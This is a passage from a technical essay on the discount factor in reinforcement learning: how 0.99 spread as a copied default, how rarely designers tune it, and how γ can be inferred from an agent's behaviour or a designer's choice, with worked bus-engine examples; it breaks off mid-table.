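| City driving, model-free | 0.99 | 0.4 s | 40 s | Goal, collision, leaving the lane, time limit |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 0.99 | 1 s on average | 100 s | Goal, collision, leaving the lane, red light, time limit |
| Choosing lanes and speed in traffic | 0.99 | 2 s | 200 s | Nothing |
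| Overtaking on a simulated track | 0.99 | One frame, length unknown | Unknown | Collision, end of track |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | 1 | 0.1 s | Infinite | Goal, collision |

Eight of the ten used γ = 0.99, though one of these is uncertain because the CARLA paper's first author only suspected that the value was 0.99, which is typical for the actor-critic algorithm A3C. Where the time step is known, it ranged from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds, so the same 0.99 meant horizons from about 3 to 200 seconds. The racing program would have needed a γ of about 0.9998 for a 200-second horizon, and the lane-choosing program would have needed about 0.39 for a 3.3-second horizon.

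Some of this spread may be sensible. A lane change takes longer than a steering correction, and a designer whose agent makes decisions less often may well want it to look further ahead in seconds. But five of the ten papers used the same simulator, CARLA, for driving around a town. Four of these used γ = 0.99, yet their horizons ranged from 10 to 100 seconds.

Episodes also varied in length within a single paper. In the intersection task, the program received a reward of 1 for crossing, and episodes lasted up to 20 seconds in scenes with a clear view and up to 60 seconds in the others. If the discount applied every 0.2 seconds, the reward for crossing at the last moment was discounted to 0.37 in the short episodes and 0.05 in the long ones.

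Readers can miscalculate the horizon even when a paper states its time step. The model-free program received a new picture of the road every 0.1 seconds but made a decision only every 0.4 seconds. Its time limit of 500 steps, or 50 seconds, is based on the shorter interval, while the discount applies once per decision. A reader who applied the discount every 0.1 seconds would calculate a horizon of 10 seconds instead of 40.

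### Missing settings as a warning sign

Only one of the ten papers, the one on CIRL (γ = 0.9), fully stated its reward function, discount factor, termination rule and time step. For six of the others, Knox and colleagues got γ at least partly from the researchers.

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means that the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the last four only calls for a closer look. An incomplete description is among the last four. It calls for a closer look because a designer who doesn't state a setting may not have thought about it enough, and writing down every setting and the reason for it might reveal mistakes. The researchers expect papers with missing details to have more flaws in their reward functions, but they call this a conjecture that nobody has yet tested on a larger sample.

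The ten papers Knox and colleagues examined don't support the conjecture. One of the stricter checks compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. CIRL's reward function, the only fully documented one, gives the crash a higher score. Only the reward functions in LeTS-Drive and the intersection paper are known to rank the parked car higher, and Knox and colleagues had to ask for γ in both cases. Ten papers are too few to refute the conjecture, but they show that a paper can omit its discount factor and still have a comparatively sound reward function.

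It is also debatable whether γ belongs in the description of the problem. Knox and colleagues include it there, but they sum rewards without a discount when they compare the two drives, because they regard the discount in episodic tasks as an aid to learning. If they are right, a missing γ is a gap in the description of the training method and only weak evidence of how carefully the designer thought about the goal.

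*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) proposes that papers report every discount used in training separately from the evaluation discount, which would normally be 1 for Atari games. This would tell readers what role each number plays, but they would still need to know why the designer chose it.

### How 0.99 spread

The discount factor of 0.99 goes back at least to the deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015, which learned to play Atari games from screen images. *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists 0.99 as DQN's original setting and keeps it. According to Lefebvre and Durand, early practitioners often take large discount factors from the Atari literature when they work with simulated environments.

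An Atari program usually acts on every fourth frame. At 60 frames per second, γ = 0.99 gives it an effective horizon of about seven seconds. If a designer copies 0.99 into a system with a different time step, the horizon in seconds changes.

Software libraries make it easy to use a value without choosing it. Nguyen and colleagues list 0.99 as the default for PPO in Stable Baselines, a widely used collection of learning algorithms. But *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) lists Stable Baselines defaults that vary by task. For PPO, γ is 0.9 on two simple control tasks, 0.99 on simulated robots and 0.999 on grid mazes. On one of the control tasks, swinging up a pendulum, the default is 0.9 for PPO but 0.99 for another algorithm, SAC.

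*Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), which describes a fast Atari-playing program, notes that reinforcement learning had used 0.99 for many years and switches to 0.997. It explains that a lower discount changes which policy is best, so even a program that maximizes its discounted score misses some of the total score. This matters only once a program plays well. The designers took 0.997 from an earlier system, MuZero Reanalyse, so the paper explains why they wanted a longer horizon but not why they settled on 333 steps.

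Designers can also inherit a formula. *XQCfD* (2026) calculates γ from episode length with the rule from *TD-MPC2*, so its lookahead of a fifth of the episode came from that rule.

### How often designers tune the discount

The discount factor γ is a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers fix before training. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues write in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) that designers typically inherit hyperparameters from earlier methods or tune them for the new method. Eimer and colleagues observe that many papers tune only two or three hyperparameters.

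*Position* (2024), an article on the limits of benchmarking, surveyed 144 reinforcement learning papers from a major 2022 conference, excluding purely theoretical ones. About half, 73, included an ablation study, in which researchers vary settings or remove components to see what difference they make. The survey doesn't count how many of these studies varied γ, so the share of papers that reported testing γ could be much lower than half. Some researchers may also have tuned it without reporting the results.

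Even Eimer and colleagues, who recommend tuning as many hyperparameters as possible, do not vary γ in any of their searches. Their largest search for PPO covers 11 settings, including λ, the other parameter that limits how far back credit reaches. For a set of procedurally generated games, they fix γ at 0.999.

One reason to leave a setting alone is the computation needed to test alternatives. *ANO* (2026) compares ways of limiting how much a policy can change in one update. It uses γ = 0.99 for every method, on both Atari games and simulated robots, but searches over other settings. It explains that testing one more pair of values for two of these settings in its new method would take 600 training runs on Atari (40 games, five random seeds and three values of a third setting). Testing another discount just as thoroughly would take as many runs.

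Some researchers do include γ in their hyperparameter searches. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) tested 100 values of γ against 100 values of each of several reward weights in a simulated moon landing, with ten random seeds per combination, or 100,000 training runs for each reward weight. The aim was to find out whether designers should tune the learning algorithm and the reward function together. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a constant from every reward and found that the best discount can change with the reward function, so a γ tuned for one version of the rewards may be wrong for the next.

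An untuned γ can also do a different kind of harm from other untuned settings. In the Atari experiments of *Metaoptimization on a Distributed System for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the learning rate affected how quickly and steadily programs learned, but not noticeably which policy they ended up with. The discount factor did change the policy, because it helps define which policy is best. More training may therefore make up for a poor learning rate, but with a poor discount it can bring the program closer to the wrong policy.

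### Does 0.99 survive because it works?

A default may last because people keep returning to it after trying alternatives. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the discount should ideally come from the task, but notes that deep reinforcement learning is generally much more stable with a γ below 1, even when the goal is an undiscounted total. The robot experiments described earlier, in which values near 0.99 did best, fit this view.

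*Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its method on mazes with discount factors of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, and 0.99 had the best average over all tasks. On one large maze, the program reached its goal in 87 percent of attempts at 0.99, compared with 66 percent at 0.98 and 51 percent at 0.995. The experimenters tied another setting to the discount factor, so the discount may not account for the whole difference. Still, a designer who used 0.99 on this maze without testing it would have been lucky, since slightly lower and higher values did much worse.

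The Atari results are more mixed. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained DER, a descendant of DQN, on 26 games and considered discounts from 0.1 to 0.999. With 40 million frames of experience, 0.99 was the best value in 12 games but the worst in *Private Eye*. In *Gopher*, the agent earned about 4.5 times as much with a discount of 0.9 as with 0.99. They conclude that no single set of hyperparameters will do well in every environment. A discount that is a good compromise across a benchmark can therefore be a poor choice for a particular task.

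Even the compromise may be wrong for a stronger learning system. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested IMPALA, a large-scale actor-critic system, on Atari games with different discounts. The scores are medians across games, with human performance at 100 percent.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 191.8% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 257.1% |
| 0.998 | 500 | 210.7% |
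| 0.999 | 1,000 | 153.0% |

The median score was about a third higher with a discount factor of 0.995 than with 0.99, which has half the horizon. The score for 0.99 is credited to the original IMPALA paper, so differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the gain. The score fell at 0.999, which helps explain why designers are wary of moving far from a value that works.

The default can fail badly outside games and robots. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three algorithms to search for promising solar-cell designs, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0, keeping all other settings the same. With 0.99, rewards stayed close to those of a random policy. One algorithm, a variant of PPO, improved only from −15.5 to −15.4 per episode with γ = 0.99, but from −15.6 to −3.1 with γ = 0. A common diagnostic would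 not have revealed the problem, because the value function explained 94 percent of the variation in returns at γ = 0.99 and only 48 percent at γ = 0. At 0.99, it had learned to predict the results of a policy that was hardly improving. The experiment tested no values in between, so it doesn't show that zero is the best choice.

In a different task, 0.99 was too low. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) trained programs to build formulas that predict stock returns, one symbol at a time. It tested five discounts from 0.5 to 1, and 1 worked best for both standard PPO and the paper's own method. As with language models, a lower discount favours short outputs, so a designer who kept 0.99 would have introduced a preference for short formulas, perhaps without noticing.

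### Telling a tested default from a copied one

*Reinforcement Learning and Video Games* (2019) describes a DQN program that started with γ = 0.99 and kept it after the experimenter compared four discounts. At 0.9 the program made no real progress in 80 rounds of training, and at 0.999 and above its scores fluctuated widely. Only 0.99 gave a steady rise. The same tuning did change another default, cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its original value. The Atari programs in *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* also use γ = 0.99, but there was no time for a tuning study. Although the two values are the same, the first is evidence that longer and shorter horizons did worse for that program on that game, while the second is evidence of what DQN's designers used.

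A test can also miss the best discount if its range is too narrow. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested DQN with five discounts on six Atari games, and 0.99 had the best median score. But 0.99 was the highest value tested, so the best discount could have been higher.

In tractography, which traces nerve fibres through brain scans, an earlier study had suggested that higher discount factors generally gave better results, but it had tried nothing below 0.85. When *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) extended the search down to 0.5, it selected values between 0.5 and 0.85 for most programs. This may be because some programs loop around inside the brain's white matter to collect more reward, and a low discount factor reduces the benefit of looping. The two studies also used different search methods and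 experimental procedures, so the wider range may not be the only reason their results differ.

A discount factor that tests well on one task may also not suit a larger version of it. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a good policy needed about 67 steps to solve the smallest problems and about 150 to solve problems twice that size. With γ = 0.99 and the original rewards, DDQN matched a policy derived from theory on the smaller problems, so a designer who tested only those would have had good reason to keep that value. On the larger problems, where an episode was longer than the effective horizon, DDQN fell 8 percent behind.

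## Recovering an unstated discount from behaviour

If the discount factor isn't available from a paper, a configuration file or the researchers who chose it, an observer can still watch what the agent does and ask which discount factors would explain its behaviour. How much this reveals about the discount factor depends mostly on whether the observer also knows the agent's rewards.

### Known rewards

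Suppose an agent with discount factor γ chooses once between two paths. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The second gives nothing at first and then 1 at every later step, which is worth γ/(1−γ). The second path is better when γ is above ½, so an observer can infer from the choice only whether γ is above or below ½.

Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (2024) use this example in *What is your discount factor?*, a paper on finding every discount for which an observed policy is optimal. They build on Smallwood's 1966 theorem. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the discounts from 0 up to 1 split into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. The policies of neighbouring intervals differ in only one state, and at the boundary between the intervals both policies have the same value in every state. The same policy can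 be optimal on two separate intervals.

The bus task has two intervals, and the boundary takes one line of algebra. With a worn engine, replacing costs the manager 0.7 more this period than keeping (−0.5 instead of 0.2). In return, the manager starts the next period with a better engine. If the manager keeps every engine, a low-mileage engine is worth 0.8/(1 − γ/2) more than a worn one, because it earns 0.8 more now and is still in good condition half the time in the next period. The manager is indifferent when

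0.7 = γ × 0.8/(1 − γ/2)

which gives γ = 14/23, or about 0.609, the threshold above which the manager should replace worn engines.

In larger tasks the equation becomes a polynomial in γ whose degree grows with the number of states. The algorithm of Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues takes an observed policy and works as follows:

1. It lists every policy that differs from the observed one in a single state.
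2. For each of these, it solves the polynomial for the discounts at which the two policies are equally good.
3. It keeps the solutions at which the observed policy is optimal, and sorts them.
4. It tests one discount between each pair of neighbouring solutions, and one between the last solution and 1, to see where the observed policy stays optimal.

Smallwood's theorem makes this computationally feasible. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible policies, but only 900 differ from the observed one in exactly one state.

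#### A four-state example, recomputed

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues illustrate the method on a four-state task with two actions, 0 and 1. They write a policy as a list of four actions, one for each state. The table compares their intervals with those that follow from the rewards and probabilities they print.

| Optimal policy | Published interval | Recomputed interval |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 to 0.38 | 0 to 0.25 |
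| [0, 1, 1, 1] | 0.38 to 0.91 | 0.25 to 0.46 |
| [1, 1, 1, 1] | 0.91 to 1 | 0.46 to 1 |

The paper gives the middle policy as [0, 1, 0, 1] but uses [0, 1, 1, 1] in the calculation that follows. Only the second can be right, because in the third state action 1 earns 4 while action 0 earns 2, and action 1 also makes the more valuable states more likely. Smallwood's theorem also rules out [0, 1, 0, 1], because it differs from each neighbouring policy in two states.

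The boundaries matter more to an observer. Someone who saw the policy [1, 1, 1, 1] would conclude from the published interval that the agent's effective horizon is at least 11 steps, but the recomputed interval supports only a horizon of about two.

Real agents are seldom perfectly optimal, so the paper also considers policies that earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible value. With ε = 0.1, it reports that [1, 1, 1, 1] fits every discount from 0.09 up to 1, instead of only those above 0.91. The lower limit of 0.09 matches the printed task if the 10 percent tolerance applies to the average value over the four states, but the paper's definition applies it in every state, which raises the limit to about 0.34. The example therefore exaggerates how much the range widens, but even a small allowance for mistakes can make an observed policy much less informative. Anyone observing a learned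 policy has to make some such allowance, usually without knowing how large it should be.

#### Changing the task to narrow the range

The last interval always extends to 1. If an agent follows the policy that is optimal in that interval, its behaviour shows a lower limit for γ but no upper limit below 1.

The observer can learn more if the task changes. In the bus task, if a replacement costs c instead of 0.5, the boundary moves to

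γ = (0.2 + c)/(0.9 + c/2)

A manager who replaces worn engines at a cost of 1.1 but not at 1.2 has a discount factor between about 0.90 and 0.93. Discount factors close to 1 are harder to tell apart. A manager with γ = 0.99 stops replacing engines at a cost of about 1.37, and one with γ = 0.999 stops at about 1.40, so an observer can distinguish them only by seeing decisions at costs between those two values.

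Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated an agent with γ = 0.9 in tasks whose rewards and probabilities changed 20 times. After each change, they computed the interval of discounts that fitted the agent's new policy and kept only those that also fitted every earlier policy. The final range was 0.90 to two decimal places in the tasks with 10 and 100 states, 0.87 to 0.90 with 20 states, and 0.87 to 0.91 with 50. These estimates are very accurate, but the conditions were favourable, since the agent was always optimal and the observer knew all the rewards and probabilities and the agent's action in every state.

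#### Noisy choices

An agent that sometimes picks the worse action reveals more about its discount factor γ, at least in principle. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(c × Q), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and c measures how consistent the agent is. These probabilities change smoothly with γ, so they carry information about it even when the best policy stays the same.

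In the bus task, the manager's choices carry little information about γ. The advantage of replacing a worn engine hardly grows with γ, so a manager with c = 1 would replace it 55.8 percent of the time at γ = 0.9 and 57.3 percent of the time at γ = 0.99. An observer would need about 4,000 decisions to tell these rates apart with any confidence. If c is also unknown, the observer needs the manager's choices for low-mileage engines as well.

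#### When no discount fits

Sometimes no exponential discount factor matches the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2025) give an example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. A person can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30), or can go home at any point (0). With the hyperbolic discount 1/(1+t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. One step later, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home.

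No exponential discount explains buying a membership and then going home, because going straight home is always better. Above γ = 0.59 the best policy is to buy and exercise, and below it the best policy is never to buy. An observer who knows the rewards can therefore conclude that the person doesn't discount exponentially or doesn't plan well, but can't tell which. Without knowing the rewards, the observer might instead conclude that the person likes buying memberships.

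### Unknown rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Most of its algorithms take the discount factor γ as given. If the rewards and γ are both unknown, behaviour in a single task can't determine γ.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) write out all the reward functions that would explain an observed policy in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extending an earlier result for a known discount. Each has the form

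R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

where s′ is the next state. V can be any set of numbers, one for each state. The penalty ζ is zero for the actions that the agent takes and zero or more for the others. Whatever V and ζ are, the observed policy is optimal for R at the discount γ.

If V is zero everywhere, the agent's own actions earn 0 and all others earn −ζ, so γ drops out of the formula. This reward function makes the observed policy optimal at every discount from 0 up to 1. For example, a manager who replaces worn engines may be planning years ahead or may simply dislike having worn engines.

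That reward function looks contrived because it only lists what the agent does and penalises everything else, but less contrived ones cause the same problem. The table gives four sets of rewards for the bus task, each with its own discount.

| Action | Reward at γ = 0.99 | Reward at γ = 0.9 | Reward at γ = 0.5 | Reward at γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a low-mileage engine | 0.57 | 1 | 2.93 | 5.34 |
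| Keep a high-mileage engine | −0.19 | 0.2 | 1.92 | 4.08 |
| Replace an engine | −0.98 | −0.5 | 1.64 | 4.31 |

The column for 0.9 contains the original rewards. The others come from the formula, with V set to the original values of 5.34 and 4.31. Each action in each state has the same value in all four columns, so a Boltzmann-rational manager would even make errors at the same rates. A manager with γ = 0 and the rewards in the last column needs no foresight, because those rewards already include the value of future rewards.

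Cheng and colleagues designed their heuristics so that a program trained with a low discount factor can act as if it had a higher one. An observer who knew the original task rewards but not the heuristic could find that the policy of a program trained at γ = 0.45 fits γ = 0.9. From behaviour, an observer can at most infer a discount factor that explains the agent's choices, which may differ from the one used in training.

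A change in the task can show which column fits the manager. Suppose the supplier begins to deliver refurbished engines, half of which are as worn as the ones they replace. The manager with γ = 0.9 stops buying them because the expected benefit falls below 0.7. The manager with γ = 0 keeps replacing worn engines because each replacement gives a reward of 4.31, whatever the condition of the engine that arrives. This test works only if the observer assumes that the reward for each action stays the same when the deliveries change.

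### What economists assume to get an answer

Economists have the same difficulty when they estimate patience from people's decisions. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hotz and Miller (1993) and Rust (1994) showed that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's discount factor, rewards and beliefs about what will happen next.

The discount factor inferred from behaviour also depends on what the person believes. A bus manager who never replaces an engine seems to have a γ below 0.609. But if the manager believes that a new engine always wears out within one period, keeping a worn engine is better at any γ below 0.875, so pessimism about engines can look like impatience. Economists often deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the frequencies in the data. The observer can then estimate the probabilities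 from the data and treat them as the person's beliefs.

A useful assumption for recovering the discount factor is an exclusion restriction, which *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes as a variable that affects expected future payoffs but not current ones. For example, an announcement that the bus route will close next year doesn't change today's fares or repair bills. If the manager stops replacing engines after the announcement, the manager must be looking ahead. The size of the reaction indicates how much weight the manager gives the future.

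Such a variable may not be enough to determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) that each exclusion restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown, but that the equation can have several solutions, although always finitely many. Suppose a person learns that an action will bring a gain of 1 in the next period and a loss of 1 in the period after that. The news adds γ − γ² to the action's value. If the person's choices show that it added 0.21, the discount factor could be 0.3 or 0.7. Both values fit because an impatient person cares little about either event, while for a patient person the gain and loss largely cancel out. A second exclusion restriction may rule out one of these values.

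The observer can also assume that the rewards follow a formula with a limited number of parameters. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* reports that the discount can then generally be identified together with the rewards. However, the inferred discount may depend on whether the assumed formula is right.

Some people also give extra weight to the present. In a common model of this present bias, a reward k periods away has the weight bδᵏ, where b is below 1 and is the same for every delay. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two exclusion restrictions to find the two unknowns, b and δ. In a problem with three periods, the person's choices in the second period depend only on the product bδ, because just one period remains. Choices in the first period also involve rewards two periods away, so the observer can separate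 b from δ.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions two other sources of information. Experimenters can put people in different environments and observe how their behaviour changes, which is much like the changing tasks of Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues. An observer can also compare experts with different planning horizons, which can reveal both the rewards and the discounts.

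Observers of AI systems may find some of these assumptions easier to defend than economists do. Such observers can often run a program thousands of times in a modified simulator, and can construct a signal that doesn't affect the immediate reward. But they can't assume that the program's beliefs match reality, especially in situations that were rare in training.

### Few demonstrations make the horizon look short

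Instead of assuming a discount, an observer could estimate it together with the rewards and pick the pair that best predicts the agent's behaviour. Xu and colleagues recommend this for prediction, not for finding the agent's true discount. Their results suggest that the two aims conflict.

They consider an expert who acts optimally for an unknown reward function at a discount γ₀. The observer sees N examples of a state and the expert's action in it, then learns a reward function at some other discount γ and computes the best policy for that pair. The loss is the value that this policy gives up, compared with the expert's, under the true rewards and γ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ,

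loss ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ)² × √[ln(|S||Π_γ|/δ)/(2N)] + R_max × (γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

The bound closely resembles the planning-loss theorem of Jiang and colleagues, but uses demonstrations instead of observed transitions. The first term is now the loss caused by inferring the rewards from too few examples, and the sum can again be smallest at a discount below γ₀.

There is a gap in the argument about Π_γ, the set of policies that some reward function makes optimal at γ. Xu and colleagues say that this set contains one policy at γ = 0 and grows with γ. They allow any reward function that has a single best immediate action in each state. But for any policy, a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others meets this condition and makes that policy optimal at any discount. So by their definition the set contains every policy even at γ = 0. Their proof works if the best immediate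 action in each state is the same for all the reward functions considered, but an observer inferring the rewards wouldn't know what that action is. The bound still favours a shorter horizon when demonstrations are scarce, but this is due to its factor of 1/(1−γ)² rather than the number of policies.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues are better evidence. They used four kinds of grid task. In two, rewards were available only at a few goal squares, and in the other two, rewards depended on nearby objects. The expert's discount was always 0.99. They counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's, and averaged this count over ten random versions of each task.

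With few demonstrations, the number of errors usually fell as γ rose, reached a minimum, and then increased sharply. The best discount was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both learning algorithms and for every amount of data. The search for the best discount tried 20 values between 0 and 0.99, so it could not have picked one above the true value of 0.99. But the discounts it picked predicted the expert's actions better than the true value did.

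The best discount factor was high when demonstrations were scarcest, dropped steeply as more arrived, and then rose again slowly. Xu and colleagues attribute the high starting point to the many states that had no examples. A long horizon lets the program infer what the expert would do in those states from the goals the expert seems to pursue. With somewhat more data, this inference matters less and overfitting becomes the main problem.

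With plentiful data, one of the two algorithms made few errors even when the discount factor γ was very low. It could assign each state its own reward, so it could copy the expert's individual actions without any foresight. The other algorithm had to build its rewards from a few features of each state, so it couldn't copy actions this way and did poorly at very low γ. Restrictions on the rewards make behaviour more informative about the discount, as they do in economics.

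An observer who assumed the best-fitting discount was the expert's own would have underestimated the expert's horizon in all of these tasks. The estimate would also have changed with the number of demonstrations, even though the expert's discount stayed at 0.99. The best-fitting discount is a guidance discount for the observer's own learning problem.

### A small error in γ and a large error in the rewards

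Observers more often assume a discount and infer only the rewards. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate note that the assumed value is typically somewhat arbitrary, and that it can be hard to tell which discount produced a given policy. They prove that, under all the standard models of how rewards lead to behaviour, an observer who assumes the wrong discount can't be sure of inferring rewards that have the same optimal policies as the true ones. They presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount would give nearly correct results.

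*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. If the assumed γ differs even slightly from the true one, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions will be below 0.5, the point at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. This holds whenever actions have some effect on the next state.

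The cause is a form of reward shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged at exactly one discount. Suppose the bus company pays a deposit of 890 whenever an engine will start the next period with low mileage, and gets 1,000 back in that next period. At γ = 0.89 the refund is worth exactly 890 now, so the scheme doesn't affect any decision. An observer who assumes γ = 0.89 and sees the manager replace only worn engines can't tell whether the scheme exists, because the ordinary bus rewards explain that behaviour with or without it.

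If the manager's discount is really 0.9, the refund is worth 900 and every deposit brings a profit of 10. The best policy is then to replace every engine in every period, even new ones. An error of 0.01 in γ would therefore leave an observer who happened to infer the rewards with deposits badly wrong about what the manager wants. A smaller error has the same effect if the deposits are larger.

The theorem describes the worst case, which can be extreme. In the example, the deposits are hundreds of times larger than the other rewards, and few algorithms would choose such an explanation when a simpler one is available. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the problem can disappear if the observer has good reason to consider only certain kinds of rewards. If just one transition in the task earns a reward, for example, the discount no longer affects which policy is best, so a wrong value does no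 harm. The error also doesn't matter to someone who only wants to copy the agent's behaviour in the same task.

Evidence about typical cases is more reassuring, though it isn't specific to discounts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites an empirical study in which Chan and colleagues tried many models of human behaviour from psychology. Wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. The same article warns against expecting an algorithm to learn both the rewards and the model of behaviour from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even if such an algorithm prefers simple explanations, some of the simple ones will always be useless.

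### What a trained system could find out about itself

A trained system that wanted to know its own discount would have some advantages over an outside observer. It usually can't look up γ, but training may have left traces, and the clearest are in the value function. Rearranging the equation for the value of a state gives

γ = (V(s) − r)/E[V(s′)]

For a low-mileage engine in the bus task, this gives (5.345 − 1)/4.828 = 0.90. A single state is enough if the values are exact, but errors make a long horizon hard to measure. At γ = 0.99, a low-mileage engine has a value of about 50, and a 1 percent error in that value shifts the estimated discount factor by 0.01. The estimate could then be anywhere from 0.98 to 1, an effective horizon of 50 steps to infinity. Averaging over many states would reduce random errors, but not a consistent bias in the value function.

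The method needs less information when the only reward comes at the end, as is common with language models. Before the final token, r is zero, so the formula becomes γ = V(s)/E[V(s′)]. On average, the value estimates should stay level from token to token if γ is 1 and rise by about 0.1 percent per token if γ is 0.999. This test doesn't require knowing what the final reward measures, as long as there are no other rewards or penalties along the way.

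But this requires a value function, and the finished policy can run without one. Some training algorithms never learn one. If the actor and critic share part of a network, the policy's activations may still contain value estimates, but a language model may be unable to put them into words.

If a language model tends to give short answers, the cause could be a discount below 1, a penalty on length, a λ below 1 in PPO, or the examples it was trained to imitate. At γ = 0.9999, each extra token reduces the discounted reward for a correct answer by about as much as a penalty of 0.0001 per token would. The model usually has no access to its training rewards, so examining its own choices leaves the same ambiguity that an outside observer faces.

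Problems that the model almost never solves could still help separate some of these causes. A discount lowers the reward for correct answers but doesn't change the reward for wrong answers that earn zero, while a per-token penalty lowers both. On these problems, a discount therefore does hardly anything to encourage short answers, but a penalty still does. A model that stops quickly on them is more likely to have been trained with a length penalty than with a discount.

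If someone asks the model for its discount and it answers "1", the answer may well be correct, since nearly all training frameworks for language models use that value. But the model could know this from published papers, without knowing anything about its own training. A more informative test would be to train several copies of a model at different discounts, with everything else the same, and ask each copy how much it values a quick answer. Another model would then read each copy's ordinary responses and estimate how much that copy values a quick answer. The copies' answers would be evidence of something beyond their visible behaviour only if they were more accurate than the other model's estimates.

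## From a chosen discount back to the designer's assumptions

Suppose a paper on a delivery robot reports γ = 0.95, and a reader concludes that the team had little data. The robot's behaviour can't settle the question, because many combinations of rewards and discount lead to the same actions. But the reader also knows that someone put 0.95 in the configuration, and can ask why. The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

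1. The team chose 0.95 and did not inherit it.
2. Scarce data decided the choice, rather than a mixture of reasons.
3. The team chose well, so 0.95 was roughly the right value for that amount of data.
4. The reader knows the surrounding facts, such as the time step, the rewards and the evaluation discount.

### Did anyone choose the number?

Designers often copy popular discount factors. If most designers would have chosen 0.99 whatever they believed, a reader can infer almost nothing about their beliefs from that value. The same habit makes an unusual value more informative, because the designer had to depart from the default.

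An example with invented numbers shows the size of both effects. Half of all designers want a short horizon and half want a long one. Whatever they want, 80 percent keep 0.99. The rest choose a value that fits, which is 0.99 for a long horizon and 0.95 for a short one. All the long-horizon designers therefore end up with 0.99, but so do 80 percent of the short-horizon designers. By Bayes' rule,

P(long | 0.99) = (0.5 × 1)/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

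so seeing 0.99 raises the probability of a long intended horizon only from 50 to 56 percent.

Seeing 0.95 would prove that the designer wanted a short horizon, which is too strong. Suppose instead that 1 percent of long-horizon designers choose 0.95 for some other reason. Then

P(short | 0.95) = (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.95

and the figure for 0.99 drops slightly, to 55 percent. The table keeps the 1 percent and varies the share of designers who never change the default.

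| Designers who keep 0.99 regardless | "Long" after seeing 0.99 | "Short" after seeing 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 99% |
| 50% | 66% | 98% |
| 80% | 55% | 95% |
| 95% | 51% | 83% |

Nobody knows the real share. Eight of the ten driving papers described earlier used 0.99, but some of those teams may have tested it. The top row applies if a team is known to have compared several discounts, but that row's 100 percent is correct only if no short-horizon designer would deliberately choose 0.99.

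### Did one reason decide it?

The 95 percent figure also depends on how rarely long-horizon designers choose 0.95. If 10 percent of them choose it because they have little data, the probability of "short" falls to 67 percent. A team may also have several reasons for its choice. If it expects some risk of early termination, has a modest dataset and uses an algorithm that is sensitive to noise, a search over discounts will produce a compromise between all three, and the number won't correspond to any single belief.

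A reader can still use the chosen discount to infer limits on the designer's assumptions, such as the minimum task length described earlier. From a deliberate choice of 0.9, a reader can also infer that at least one reason for discounting was strong, but not which one. These limits don't hold if something else serves the discount's purpose, such as another regulariser or a heuristic that already includes long-term value.

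Another way to separate the reasons is to ask the designer again under different conditions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) does this for rewards. A program proposes the new environments that should best narrow down what the designer wants, and the designer writes a reward for each. For discounts, we would ask the designer how γ should change when the circumstances do. The table lists the answers we would expect for each reason.

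| Change | Task may stop early | Data are scarce | Long returns are noisy | Copied default |
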